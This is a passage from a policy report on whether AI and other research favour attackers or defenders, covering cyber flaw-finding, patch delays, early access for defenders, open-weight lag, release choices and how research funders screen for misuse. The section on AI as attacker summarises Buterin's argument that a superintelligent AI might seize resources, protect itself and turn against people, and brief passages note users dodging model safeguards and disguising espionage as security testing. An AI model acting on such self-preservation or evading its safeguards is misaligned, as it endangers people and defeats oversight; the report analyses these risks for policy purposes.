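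Companies tend to increase their security spending only after a successful attack, and their customers suffer part of the harm when personal data leaks. Even copying today's best practice may not be enough. The paper cites 2017 research in which specialists took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working attack. A company that installed updates within two weeks would often have been in time, but it will usually be too late if AI reduces the three weeks to three days.

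Lohn is more hopeful about small organisations. He thinks they could gain more from AI defenders than large companies, which already employ experts and have larger networks to protect. But his argument is about what AI could do for small organisations, not how they are likely to use it, which is the paper's concern. The paper's argument seems more persuasive for the next few years, because most British businesses in the survey hadn't adopted two-factor authentication, even though it is cheap and easy to obtain.

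Protection that requires no effort from the organisation could narrow the gap between the leading and trailing edges. The paper notes that some of the leading companies' spending already protects people who use Apple's devices or run their services on Google's computers. A funder might do more for slow organisations by paying for automatic updates or securely hosted software than by giving them another tool to run.

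### Giving defenders first access

Some AI companies try to give defenders a lead. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI has a programme called Daybreak. The reasoning follows the 100-flaw example, where a search tool that only defenders have always reduces the number of open flaws.

Anthropic reported that its preview model had autonomously found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. If so, the makers of that software had a lot to gain from seeing the results before anyone else. But this is the developer's own claim, and it concerns finding flaws rather than repairing them. The British and American tests from July independently support the view that the strongest closed models are capable attackers, but don't show how many flaws defenders have fixed because of early access. To establish that, the maintainers would have to say which reports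 they had confirmed and patched, and someone would have to measure how many systems had installed the patches.

The value of a lead also depends on how quickly the slowest users install patches. Suppose defenders have a tool for six months before attackers get something similar, and maintainers publish their patches after two months. An organisation that needs another 60 to 90 days to install them will finish at least a month before the attackers catch up. A hospital that needs 491 days will remain exposed for about a year after the attackers catch up. The lead may also be short, since open-weight models are narrowing the gap with closed ones.

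AI developers have to decide who counts as a defender. The group that used Anthropic's coding agent for espionage passed the work off as defensive security testing, so developers can't rely on what users say they are doing. They could check users' identities and employers instead, but that would favour large companies. Volunteers who maintain open-source software may find it harder to prove their credentials, although Lohn thinks smaller contributors could benefit most from AI that reviews their code.

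Restricted access can also end suddenly. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

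An organisation that relied on such a model to monitor its network would have needed a replacement immediately, but a patch keeps working after the model that wrote it becomes unavailable. Defenders who might lose access to a model may therefore do better to use it first to repair software, and only later for continuous monitoring.

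## Can general-purpose AI be classified at all?

General-purpose AI is hard to classify because a single model can favour defence in one domain and offence in another. It might help people who repair software more than people who break into it, but help someone who spreads a disease more than the doctors trying to stop it.

Giving such a model one label requires weighing these effects against each other. Suppose the model prevents $2 billion of computer crime a year but raises the annual chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by one in 10,000. The expected cost of the added risk is $1 billion a year, so the model seems to favour defence overall. If the added risk is one in 1,000, the expected cost is $10 billion a year and the model seems to favour offence. Nobody can currently measure the risk precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

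The label also depends on who can use the model and under what conditions. Bengio and colleagues note that the balance in computer security depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards. For example, operators of critical services find it hard to adopt AI security tools because there is no standard way to check that the tools are reliable, while attackers can use AI without such a check. A good testing standard could therefore help defenders without any change to the models.

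### Why leading developers get a head start

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a theory of who gets a new capability and when. They express a model's performance, *p*, as:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on computing power for training, *f*ₕ converts that money into computation, and *f*ₐ converts the computation into performance. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the same money buys more performance each year. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. The same performance also costs less each year, which they call the access effect. Smaller developers therefore gain capabilities that only the leaders used to have, while the leaders gain new ones.

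Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which means the cost halved about every six months. If the cost of a dangerous capability fell as fast, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach it about 21 months after the leader, and one with a hundredth of the budget would reach it after about three and a half years.

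Pilz and colleagues argue that the leaders may be able to use this interval for defence, for example by searching widely used software for flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even if others catch up in quality, the leaders can still run many more copies of their models.

This is a theory, illustrated with conceptual graphs. In its simplest form, it assumes that budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from better methods, and developers can use only models they have trained themselves. The first two assumptions probably understate the leaders' advantage. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4, and leading companies now publish much less about their methods. But the third assumption overstates the advantage, because people can download an open-weight model or steal a closed one.

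### Where a better model isn't enough

An attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the attack, not the best one. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model.

Suppose a model needs a score of 60 on some scale to design the agent and 95 to find the cure. If the leader has reached 80 when the attacker reaches 60, the leader still can't find the cure, despite the 20-point lead. But if finding and repairing a software flaw both require 60, the leader could have started repairs long before the attacker was able to find the flaw.

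The leader's advantage also shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves them very little. Near a ceiling, the outcome depends mainly on how hard defence is in that domain. In the 100-flaw example, even perfect search tools helped defenders only if enough systems were patched. Running more copies of a model can speed up a search through code but can't shorten a vaccine trial much.

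Leading developers may not always have a head start. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, used about a thousandth as much computation as GPT-3. A small laboratory could therefore be the first to build a specialised model with a dangerous capability in biology. Large developers may also not discover what their own models can do until after release, in which case attackers and defenders find out at the same time.

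Defenders may need permission as well as a good model. A system that stops attacks automatically may need access to private networks, and one that detects manipulation may need to read people's messages. Pilz and colleagues think governments might have to authorise such systems and pay for them. Negotiating the authorisation and funding could easily use up several months of a short lead.

### How long is the lead now?

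The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones roughly indicates how long defenders have before a capability becomes available to everyone. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, reported in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on the group's index of general capability. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, the group had estimated the lag at three months, or about 7 points. The change is too small to show that the lag is growing.

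The lag seems to be longer in computer security. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on its cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. This is still far less than the 21 months in the cost example, partly because people who download a model don't have to pay to train it.

Some defences can reach people within seven months. A browser that updates itself can protect most of its users in weeks. But hospitals take more than a year on average to install a patch. A vaccine developed as fast as the first Covid vaccines would also take more than seven months, and cleaner indoor air would take longer still.

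Epoch also found a weakness in software that updates quickly. Firefox's developers publish the code of some security fixes before they send the update to users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. The developers had already found and repaired these flaws, so a better tool for finding flaws would not have helped. They could shorten the delay by sending out updates sooner, or keep the fixes private until the update is ready.

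Faster adoption can help defenders more than a longer lead. Suppose defenders have a four-month lead and protect 20% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. When the lead ends, 41% of the systems are still vulnerable. Extending the lead to seven months would reduce that to 21%, while doubling the monthly rate to 40% would reduce it to 13%.

The lag is an imperfect measure of how much time defenders have. They have more if a developer gives them private access before releasing a model, and less if nobody notices the capability at first. Open-weight models may also have already caught up on a dangerous task, even if they lag on average across many tests. But on these figures, defenders can't count on even a year, so they need to prepare ways of distributing a defence before the capability appears.

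### Developing AI for defence without strengthening attack

Bengio and colleagues think AI can strengthen society's defences, but warn that developing it for this purpose may also make attacks easier. In 2025, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for software flaws, reportedly stopped an attempt to exploit one, but a similar agent could find flaws for an attacker. A system that helps a government make sense of large amounts of data could also help it watch its citizens.

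Bengio and colleagues cite studies including Lohn's paper on cyber conflict and RAND's study of biology. Both give reasons to expect that AI will change the balance, but neither measures how often a defensive project ends up helping attackers. The warning that this can happen is plausible, since many defensive tools have an obvious offensive use, but nobody knows how large the effect is. The report by Bengio and colleagues leaves open how to steer the balance towards safety and makes no policy recommendations.

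Some kinds of defensive AI seem less useful to attackers than others. A tool that finds flaws in software produces a list of possible ways to break in. DARPA's TRACTOR project instead aims to translate old C code into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. An attacker would gain little from a copy of the translator, because it produces software with fewer flaws. A funder worried about strengthening attack could therefore prefer tools that remove whole classes of flaws to tools that find them one at a time.

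Developers can also make a model less general. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective as defences added afterwards at preventing people from retraining a model for harm. A model meant for repairing software needs little detailed knowledge of viruses that infect people. Leaving this out could reduce the risk in biology while preserving most of the model's value to defenders. However, filtering can also remove useful knowledge, and it is difficult to do accurately on very large datasets.

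### When the AI system might be the attacker

Buterin treats AI as an exception among technologies because a superintelligent system might itself attack people. So far, AI has only been a tool for human attackers.

In his 2023 essay, Buterin compares the arrival of superintelligence to humans surpassing monkeys, rather than to inventions such as the printing press and the aeroplane. His main argument is that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from acquiring resources and protecting itself. People occupy a planet full of resources and could threaten the AI's safety, so it might have reason to act against them. Developers could tell it to protect people, but Buterin thinks nobody knows how to make this work reliably in unexpected situations. He calls the argument speculative but takes it seriously because it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny.

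He expects that some people would survive a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic and could rebuild, but a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors. If so, local food production and other recovery measures, which he values highly against other threats, would be much less useful.

The case for using the leaders' head start also fails if the leading developer can't control its own model, which would be the most capable one, because it would have nothing stronger to defend itself with. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that it could be hard to use such models for defence. Even if the leader recognised the danger and kept its model switched off, falling costs would eventually let someone else build a similar one.

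Buterin doubts that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check, partly because of his experience with Ethereum. Its community tries to prevent any one program from running most of the network. The share of the dominant program, Prysm, fell from over 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked deliberately to reduce it. He expects a balance between superintelligent systems to be even harder to maintain.

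Bostrom, by contrast, counted superintelligence as worth promoting in 2002, because it might remove other dangers and people would have to face its risks eventually anyway. The order in which technologies arrive might therefore matter. Suppose nanotechnology and superintelligence each carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and the total risk is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 20%. But if hurrying leaves less time to make superintelligence safe and raises its risk above 36%, it would be better to wait.

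Buterin partly agrees. He thinks someone will eventually build superintelligence unless a world government is powerful enough to stop every small group from trying. But he would rather see people develop AI that works closely with them than hurry to build an independent superintelligence. The work would begin with tools that take human feedback at every step and might lead to brain-computer interfaces. People might then keep up with AI instead of competing against it.

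The dispute therefore depends mainly on whether people could control a superintelligence, and whether more time would help them learn how. Depending on that control, it might be either the best defence ever built or the worst attacker. Calling superintelligence defence-favouring assumes that people will be able to control it, which nobody has shown. Bostrom's argument for developing it early also looks weaker than it did in 2002, because AI has advanced much faster than the destructive self-copying machines that superintelligence was supposed to protect people from.

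### A model, a capability or a release decision

The label "defence-favouring" or "offence-favouring" could apply to a whole general-purpose AI model, to one of its capabilities, or to a decision about releasing it.

| What gets the label | What the assessor has to compare | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Its total help to attackers and to defenders, in every domain | The effects differ between domains and change with access |
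| A capability, such as finding software flaws | Its help to each side in one domain | The answer still depends on who has it first and how fast defenders act |
| A release decision | One way of releasing the model against another, or against not releasing it | Somebody has to predict what would happen in each case |

Labelling a whole model as defence-favouring or offence-favouring is the least useful way to classify general-purpose AI. The label combines effects that people can't measure on a common scale, and it may become wrong when the developer changes who has access.

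A single capability is easier to assess than a general-purpose system, because researchers can test how much it helps attackers and defenders with specific tasks. But the same search tool can favour either side depending on who has it, as the 100-flaw example showed, so these tests are necessary but not enough to classify it.

Assessing a release decision gives the most usable answer, because the decision specifies who gets the model, when, and with what safeguards. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that only the company can use to models published without restrictions, along with their data and code. An assessor could compare giving software maintainers six months of early access to a model with publishing its weights immediately, and might conclude that early access favours defence even if the model's overall effect is unknown.

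The level of access also affects which capabilities people can use. A company that runs a model on its own computers can offer help with code while blocking dangerous requests about biology, although determined users sometimes get round such blocks. If it publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards much more easily. Starting with limited access makes sense when a model's effect is uncertain, because the company can widen access later but can't take back published weights.

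Open weights can also help defenders. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company, and outside researchers can study the model and find its faults. For a model with little dangerous capability, these benefits may easily justify publishing the weights.

One way to assess a release is by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. If an equally capable open-weight model is available, publishing another may add very little. But Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can accumulate. If each of ten releases raises the chance of an attack by 5%, the chance ends up about 63% higher, even though each release looked acceptable on its own. An assessor should therefore also compare the current risk with the risk at a fixed date in the past.

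The decision to release a model may come years after a funder awards the grant. Pilz and colleagues note that performance tends to improve smoothly but new capabilities can appear abruptly, so applicants may not know what their model will be able to do. The funder could assess the intended capability when it awards the grant and leave the decision about release until the researchers have tested the finished model.

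## What do research funders already ask applicants to disclose, and does it work?

Many research funders already ask applicants about possible harm. Some put a single question on the application form, while others withhold funding until a panel has finished its review. AI conferences have tried similar questions, although conferences control what researchers publish rather than what they study.

| Scheme | What people report | When | Who reviews it | What can follow | Evidence of effect |
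|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint policy of three UK funders | Whether the work carries a risk of misuse | With the application | Referees and funding committees | Questions, conditions or refusal | Hard for outsiders to study, because applications are confidential |
| EU research programmes | Ethics and security issues, including misuse | With the application | Staff and independent experts | Extra requirements or a deeper assessment | Experts can compare their own findings with the applicant's |
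| US policy on high-risk biology | Whether the work could make a biological agent more dangerous | Before applying, and throughout the project | The institution, the funding agency and a national body | Changes to the experiments, refusal or penalties | None yet |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Risks to society and plans to reduce them | With the application | A panel of academics | The funder waits for the panel before paying | Surveys and interviews |
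| AI conferences | Possible effects of the finished research | With the paper | Conference reviewers | Conditions or rejection | Comparisons of papers before and after review |
| US research-security rules | Foreign ties and other funding | With the application, and when they change | Universities and funding agencies | Conditions, refusal or penalties | Officials can check the answers, but the effect on security is less clear |

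### Questions on the application form

In 2005 three British funders, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), the Medical Research Council (MRC) and the charitable foundation Wellcome, adopted a joint policy on misuse. They added a question about misuse to their application forms and told referees and funding committees to consider the risk too. This takes very little effort and makes every applicant think about misuse at least once. But an applicant who has never thought about how an attacker might use the work can honestly answer that there is no risk.

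The European Union uses a longer form. Applicants to Horizon 2020, its research programme until 2020, completed a checklist of the ethics issues they saw in their own work. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, they had to write a detailed annex only if they declared an issue. This gave them a small incentive not to declare any.

The programme therefore checked proposals even when applicants had declared no issues. After scientific reviewers had chosen the proposals to fund, European Research Council staff looked through those that raised no immediate concern and decided which needed full screening. In another part of the programme, most chosen proposals went straight to screening by at least two outside experts. Serious or complicated cases then got a deeper assessment. The current programme, Horizon Europe, also has security questions,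 including whether someone could use the results for crime or terrorism.

Many funders also ask about a project's wider effects, but mainly about the good ones. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders such as the US National Science Foundation tend to refer to "public benefit" or the needs of society. Applicants could mention harm, but that would give the funder a reason to reject their application.

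### American rules on dangerous biology

The United States has replaced its rules for the riskiest biological research twice since the start of 2024. The May 2024 policy combined separate rules for dual-use research of concern and for experiments that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. Researchers had to assess their own projects, and their institutions then reviewed any that seemed to fall under the policy. The riskiest projects also needed review by a federal department.

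That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a biological agent properties that make it more dangerous. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025), a study of how biosafety staff judged the policy, describes it as "quickly rescinded". The policy was not in force long enough for anyone to learn whether it made research safer.

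Officials took more than 14 months to produce a replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It works as follows:

1. Before applying, the lead researcher decides whether the project is or might become dangerous gain-of-function research, and attests to this in writing.
2. The researcher's institution certifies that the application is accurate. If the project might qualify, a group of at least five experts at the institution helps the researcher to write an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
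3. The funding agency checks the attestations for every proposal it is considering.
4. If the agency wants to fund a project that might qualify, the researcher and the institution's experts write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. A single national review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
5. Once the project has started, the institution reviews it at least once a year. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop and notify the agency within 24 hours.

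To meet the definition of dangerous research, work must aim at, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. It must also be capable of causing serious harm to society, for example by overwhelming hospitals.

These seven outcomes closely match those in a 2012 policy, but that policy applied only to 15 listed agents and toxins. The new one applies to any biological agent, so it also covers newly engineered viruses, which would not be on any list. However, agreeing on what an experiment might do to a virus is much harder than checking whether the virus is on a list.

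ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, its summary of the policy of the same name, that a single clear standard has replaced several "complex and subjective" policies. The new standard still depends on judgement. For example, research has the "potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but experts might disagree about whether a 1% chance is non-trivial.

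Under the policy, an agency can withdraw funding from a researcher or institution that breaks the rules and bar them from federal life-sciences money for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns that institutions could also face claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The national review body may audit up to 25% of the negative attestations each year, so a wrong one that got past the funding agency would have at least a 75% chance of escaping a random audit.

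Applicants who truthfully answer "yes" have also faced long delays. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the National Institutes of Health told researchers in July that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would remain paused until it had issued its own requirements. The government gave agencies 90 days to set up the national review body and 120 days to issue guidance, so the deadlines are in mid-October and mid-November 2026, although another passage of the policy allows 180 days for the guidance. A project that stopped in May 2025 could therefore have waited a year and a half for a review process to be set up, which gives applicants who are unsure how to answer a strong reason to choose "no".

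The policy also has gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (May 2025) noted that federal policy generally did not cover privately funded research. Universities that support federally funded research of this kind must now report similar private work each year, but the government only encourages companies without federal money to follow equivalent rules. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity that the government considers a threat. A team could therefore use AI to design a more dangerous virus, and would normally face the ban only when it proposed to make one.

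### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Under federal rules, ethics boards at American universities must protect the people who take part in a study and should not consider the long-range effects of applying its results. Much AI research has no such participants, so many boards decline to review it. Stanford University created the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to fill this gap. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) reports on the review's first year, which covered 41 proposals to the university's institute for AI research (HAI).

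Applicants had to describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, usually in about a page. HAI selected the proposals it wanted to fund based on their merits, then sent them to a panel of academics from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and history. At least two panel members read each proposal and rated their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then met to discuss the most difficult cases. HAI made the final decision but released no money until the panel had finished.

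The panel asked all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones to respond. It consulted three of the small projects more than once. It eventually supported all 41 because it thought their plans for dealing with the risks were adequate.

In early versions of the process, applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The organisers therefore began to require them to explain how they would reduce each risk in the design of the project. The results varied:

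- A team building AI tutors committed to designing them for classrooms with a teacher present, after the panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers.
- A team working on satellite images acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use its models for surveillance. It argued that such governments could already collect the data they needed, so the project would add little. The panel replied that merely naming the danger would not prevent it, but did not insist on an answer.
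- A team developing sensors to detect stress at work recognised that employers might misuse them. Its reply to the panel covered data protection but not what would happen once companies sold the sensors. The panel accepted a promise to explain the privacy measures in every paper.

The satellite team's argument about uplift may have been right, but the team had an interest in making it.

Applicants also missed many possible misuses. They mentioned dual use in 10 of the 35 small proposals, and the panel raised it in eight more. Bernstein and colleagues counted only panel concerns that the applicants had not already identified, so applicants had noticed a dual-use risk in just over half of the 18 proposals where anyone did. Some of the panel's concerns may have been unimportant, and both groups may have missed others, but the result suggests that a funder shouldn't rely on applicants' answers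 alone.

Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey afterwards, and 58% said the process had influenced the design of their research. That figure is consistent with 15 of 26 respondents, and Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. All were willing to go through the process again, although 37% of those the panel had not asked for a response would do so only if they had to.

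Interviews suggest a smaller effect. Only four of 16 researchers could name a specific change to their project. One engineer said the team might rebuild its whole study around privacy, and another researcher had changed how the project dealt with privacy and dual use. Six expected the process to influence their work but had not yet got far enough to name a change. Five saw no effect, and one had already collected the data the panel was worried about.

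These reports cannot show how much the ESR changed research, because nobody recorded what the researchers would have done without it and there was no comparison group. Some researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review, so they may have been unusually willing to make changes. Researchers on twelve projects did not answer the survey, and if the ESR influenced none of those projects, the share of small projects it influenced would fall to about 38%. "Influenced" could also mean anything from a new research question to a reworded paragraph.

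Even a real change in a plan may not reduce harm. In the survey, 73% agreed that the ESR had made public criticism of their project less likely, but a project can avoid criticism because it has become safer or because its researchers describe it more carefully.

The National Science Foundation asked for advice about ethics in research funding. In its response, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals by late 2024, involving more than 250 researchers and over $67 million. These figures are good evidence that a university can run such a process for several years without researchers abandoning it. Finding out whether the process improves the research would require comparing the projects before and after review.

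### What authors change after a conference review

In 2020, NeurIPS, a large AI conference, began requiring authors to add a statement about the broader impact of their work. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), reviewing later research in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, note that authors varied in how far they discussed harms and limitations. NeurIPS had said it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. This made it safer for authors to be honest, but gave them little reason to investigate harms they did not already know about.

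In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that also covered subjects such as reproducibility, and published ethics guidelines. The checklist probably suits theoretical papers better, since their authors may have no specific harm to describe. It also gives authors specific questions, which some of Stanford's researchers wanted too. One complained that the ESR had in effect asked applicants to find flaws in their own story. In 2021 NeurIPS also accepted several papers on condition that their authors addressed ethical concerns, and rejected one on ethical grounds.

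Nishi and colleagues then looked at a different conference, ICLR, because it publishes every submission and review. Its reviewers can tick a box to flag an ethical concern. Of 47,893 submissions, 2,498 had a flag, and 1,857 of those were rejected or withdrawn. The team searched for later versions of these papers and confirmed 446. They then compared each later version with the original submission to see whether the authors had changed the part of the research that worried the reviewer.

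| What the authors changed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible that related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a discussion of limitations | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The changes to methods and procedures included removing details that could identify people, adding safety tests and restricting access to data. But in 83% of cases the authors did not change the research itself.

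The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the conference rejected the paper. The next conference would probably assign new reviewers who knew nothing about the flag. Nishi and colleagues therefore recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper.

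The 17% figure could understate the effect of flags, because the study covers only papers that authors published or submitted elsewhere, not projects they abandoned. If authors had dropped another 100 projects because of a flag, 176 out of 546, or 32%, would have changed course. Some flags may also have required no change, because they were mistaken or concerned something the authors were already handling properly. The figure could also be too high, because authors may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. Only three of the 25 researchers invited for interviews replied, so the interviews are weak evidence about authors in general.

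The evidence does not show which approach changes more research. Outsiders judged the ICLR papers, while Stanford's researchers judged themselves, so the difference between the 17% and Stanford's 58% is not evidence that a funder's review works three times as well. The four out of 16 who could name a specific change are a fairer comparison, but the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 7% to 52%.

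A funder probably still has more influence than a conference. By the time reviewers see a paper, its authors have usually collected their data and finished most of their experiments. If they are rejected, they can try another conference the following month. Applicants to HAI had to satisfy the panel before receiving any money, and most had not started the work.

### Facts, forecasts and promises

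American research-security rules use a different kind of disclosure to try to stop foreign governments from exploiting federally funded research. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) describes five types of measure: disclosure requirements, bans on joining certain foreign recruitment programmes, training for researchers, security programmes at universities, and risk assessment by federal agencies.

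These rules mostly concern whom researchers work with and how they behave, rather than what they discover. This is consistent with President Reagan's 1985 directive that basic research results should normally be open, and that the government should classify any it needs to keep secret.

Applicants must report their other funding, including support in kind. Columbia University's *DOD Researcher Disclosure Requirements* explains how its staff can download a list of a researcher's other proposals and awards at Columbia, but the researcher must add any from elsewhere. The Defense Department judges these disclosures using a published table, which it updated in March 2026. The table sets out which actions rule out funding by law, and when an applicant must or should reduce a risk before receiving money.

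If an applicant doesn't mention a paid post at a foreign university, an investigator who finds the contract can prove that the answer was false, because the contract already existed when the applicant signed the form. But suppose another applicant estimates that a new method has a 1% chance of helping an attacker, and five years later somebody uses it in an attack. The attack does not prove that the estimate was wrong, let alone dishonest, because about one in 100 projects with a correctly estimated 1% chance should end this way.

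The US policy on high-risk biology requires applicants to name their foreign collaborators, which is a factual disclosure, and to say whether an experiment might make a virus more dangerous, which is a forecast. The False Claims Act suits factual disclosures better, because it applies to people who know that a claim is false or are reckless about whether it is true. A researcher whose careful forecast turned out to be wrong should have a good defence. But under the policy, researchers may also lose their funding for failing to recognise "unanticipated" dangerous research, so it could penalise honest mistakes as well as lies.

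Disclosure of facts is easier to enforce, but those facts may not be good measures of risk. Most researchers with a foreign post are not helping a foreign government to steal anything, and a researcher who is helping one may have no post to declare. The Congressional Research Service leaves open for Congress the question of whether the rules are effective, and warns that some of them may discourage foreign-born scientists from working in the United States, where more than 20% of the science and technology workforce was born abroad.

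Promises are harder to check than facts but easier to check than forecasts. Anyone can read the stress-sensor team's papers to see whether they explain the privacy measures as promised, but nobody can verify how employers will use the sensors in ten years. Anyone can also check whether Balvi's grantees have published their work, as their grants require. A funder can enforce a promise without proving what would have happened otherwise, although keeping the promise may do little to prevent harm.

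### Does any scheme ask which side gains more?

None of the schemes in the table directly asks applicants whether their work would help attackers or defenders more. The British and European questions are mainly about whether the work could be misused, and the maker of a door lock and the maker of a lock pick would both have to answer yes. Such a question can also flag a very large share of projects. At Stanford, either the applicants or the panel saw a dual-use risk in about half of the small projects.

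The US policy on high-risk biology comes closest. Under a footnote in the policy, reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against the harm it might do. If a team wanted to make a drug-resistant virus in order to test a better drug, reviewers would have to weigh the protection the new drug might offer against the danger of the resistant virus.

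However, this comparison happens only when a project seems dangerous. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that some infectious-disease experts fear the policy will make the country less prepared for outbreaks. They may be wrong about the size of the effect, but the policy gives officials much stronger reasons to stop risky research than to support research that protects people.

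Stanford's panel also considered benefits of every kind, including those unrelated to defence. More accurate satellite images, for example, might help farmers without protecting them from an attack. One medical researcher said the process had not helped with the hardest part, deciding whether a project's benefits outweighed its risks.

All these schemes also examine one project at a time, whereas Sandbrink and his co-authors wanted funders to consider how technologies affect one another. Suppose the team with the resistant virus applied for federal money alongside a team developing a cheaper air filter. The virus team would need a detailed assessment of risks and benefits. The filter team would attest that its work was not dangerous, as would a team studying eel migration. The funder could not tell from those two attestations that only the filter protects people from the virus.

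## What would an offence-defence disclosure ask for, and who could judge the answers?

A funder would have to ask every applicant how the work might change the balance between attack and defence to distinguish the air filter from the study of eels. Nobody seems to have published a detailed form for this. The nearest proposals either leave the judgement to the funder's staff or list things for funders to consider, without saying what applicants should write.

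### The nearest proposals

In 2023 DARPA asked for advice on the ethical, legal and societal effects of new technology. *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk* (2023), a reply from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that better forecasting would let the agency anticipate which technologies will favour offence and which defence, and so influence the order in which they arrive. It recommends that DARPA, when considering a proposal, first consult a wide range of people to identify risks. Forecasters would then estimate how likely an adversary is to misuse, steal or copy the technology within a given time, and how much damage this could do. Red teams, whose job is to look for weaknesses, would review the estimates.

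These estimates, like the National Academies' framework, mostly describe the attacker's side, so a funder would also need to know how much the technology helps defenders.

IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, has put similar questions to its own programme managers. In The Cipher Brief's *Getting the Intelligence Edge with High Risk High Payoff Research*, IARPA's Jason Matheny said the agency asked them whether they would regret having invented a technology if it leaked, whether it had built-in safeguards that would still work, and whether it gave the United States an asymmetric advantage. The last question is about which country gains, so the answer could be yes even for a technology that doesn't favour defence, such as a better stealth bomber.

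Two essays on Gitcoin's website propose ways for funders to evaluate d/acc projects. *d/acc Ecosystem* (Owocki, 2026) includes a "defense-offense ratio" among five things to assess but gives no method for calculating it, so two reviewers could easily disagree. For example, Owocki first lists encryption among the technologies where defence dominates, but later says its net balance needs a more careful assessment because criminals use it too.

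In *The d/acc Ecosystem*, Owocki and Schmachtenberger (2026) suggest a disclosure that applicants could realistically write, a two-sentence account of which attack a project defends against and how the defence works. They also want evaluators to ask whether someone could use the project for offence, as when a tool for detecting fake videos helps people make better fakes.

Adding a question to an application form is relatively easy. UKRI, the main public research funder in Britain, announced in *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse* that British grant applications would include a new question on ethics and responsible research from early 2026, to help applicants meet its expectations about misuse. A funder could add questions about defenders alongside it.

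### Separate answers instead of one label

The simplest form would ask applicants to label their work "favours defence", "favours offence" or "neutral". They could complete it in a minute, and the funder could easily count the results. But a reviewer who disagreed with a label would not know which of the applicant's assumptions to question.

Simple rules about purpose have a similar weakness. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, most German universities have adopted "civil clauses", which commit them to research for peaceful purposes. SIPRI adds that research with exclusively civilian aims can involve technology with unintended military uses, including in weapons of mass destruction. A tool for finding software flaws would probably satisfy a civil clause whether its makers gave it to software maintainers or published it.

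A funder could avoid judging purposes by asking only about observable features. The University of Antwerp's *Defence related research* describes the European Union's classification of dual-use goods as objective because it follows a regulation rather than anyone's interpretation. An inspector can also test some safeguards. When satellite navigation became commercially available, for example, DARPA limited the speed and altitude at which it would work, according to the Institute for Progress. But features alone don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more, which is what the funder wants to know.

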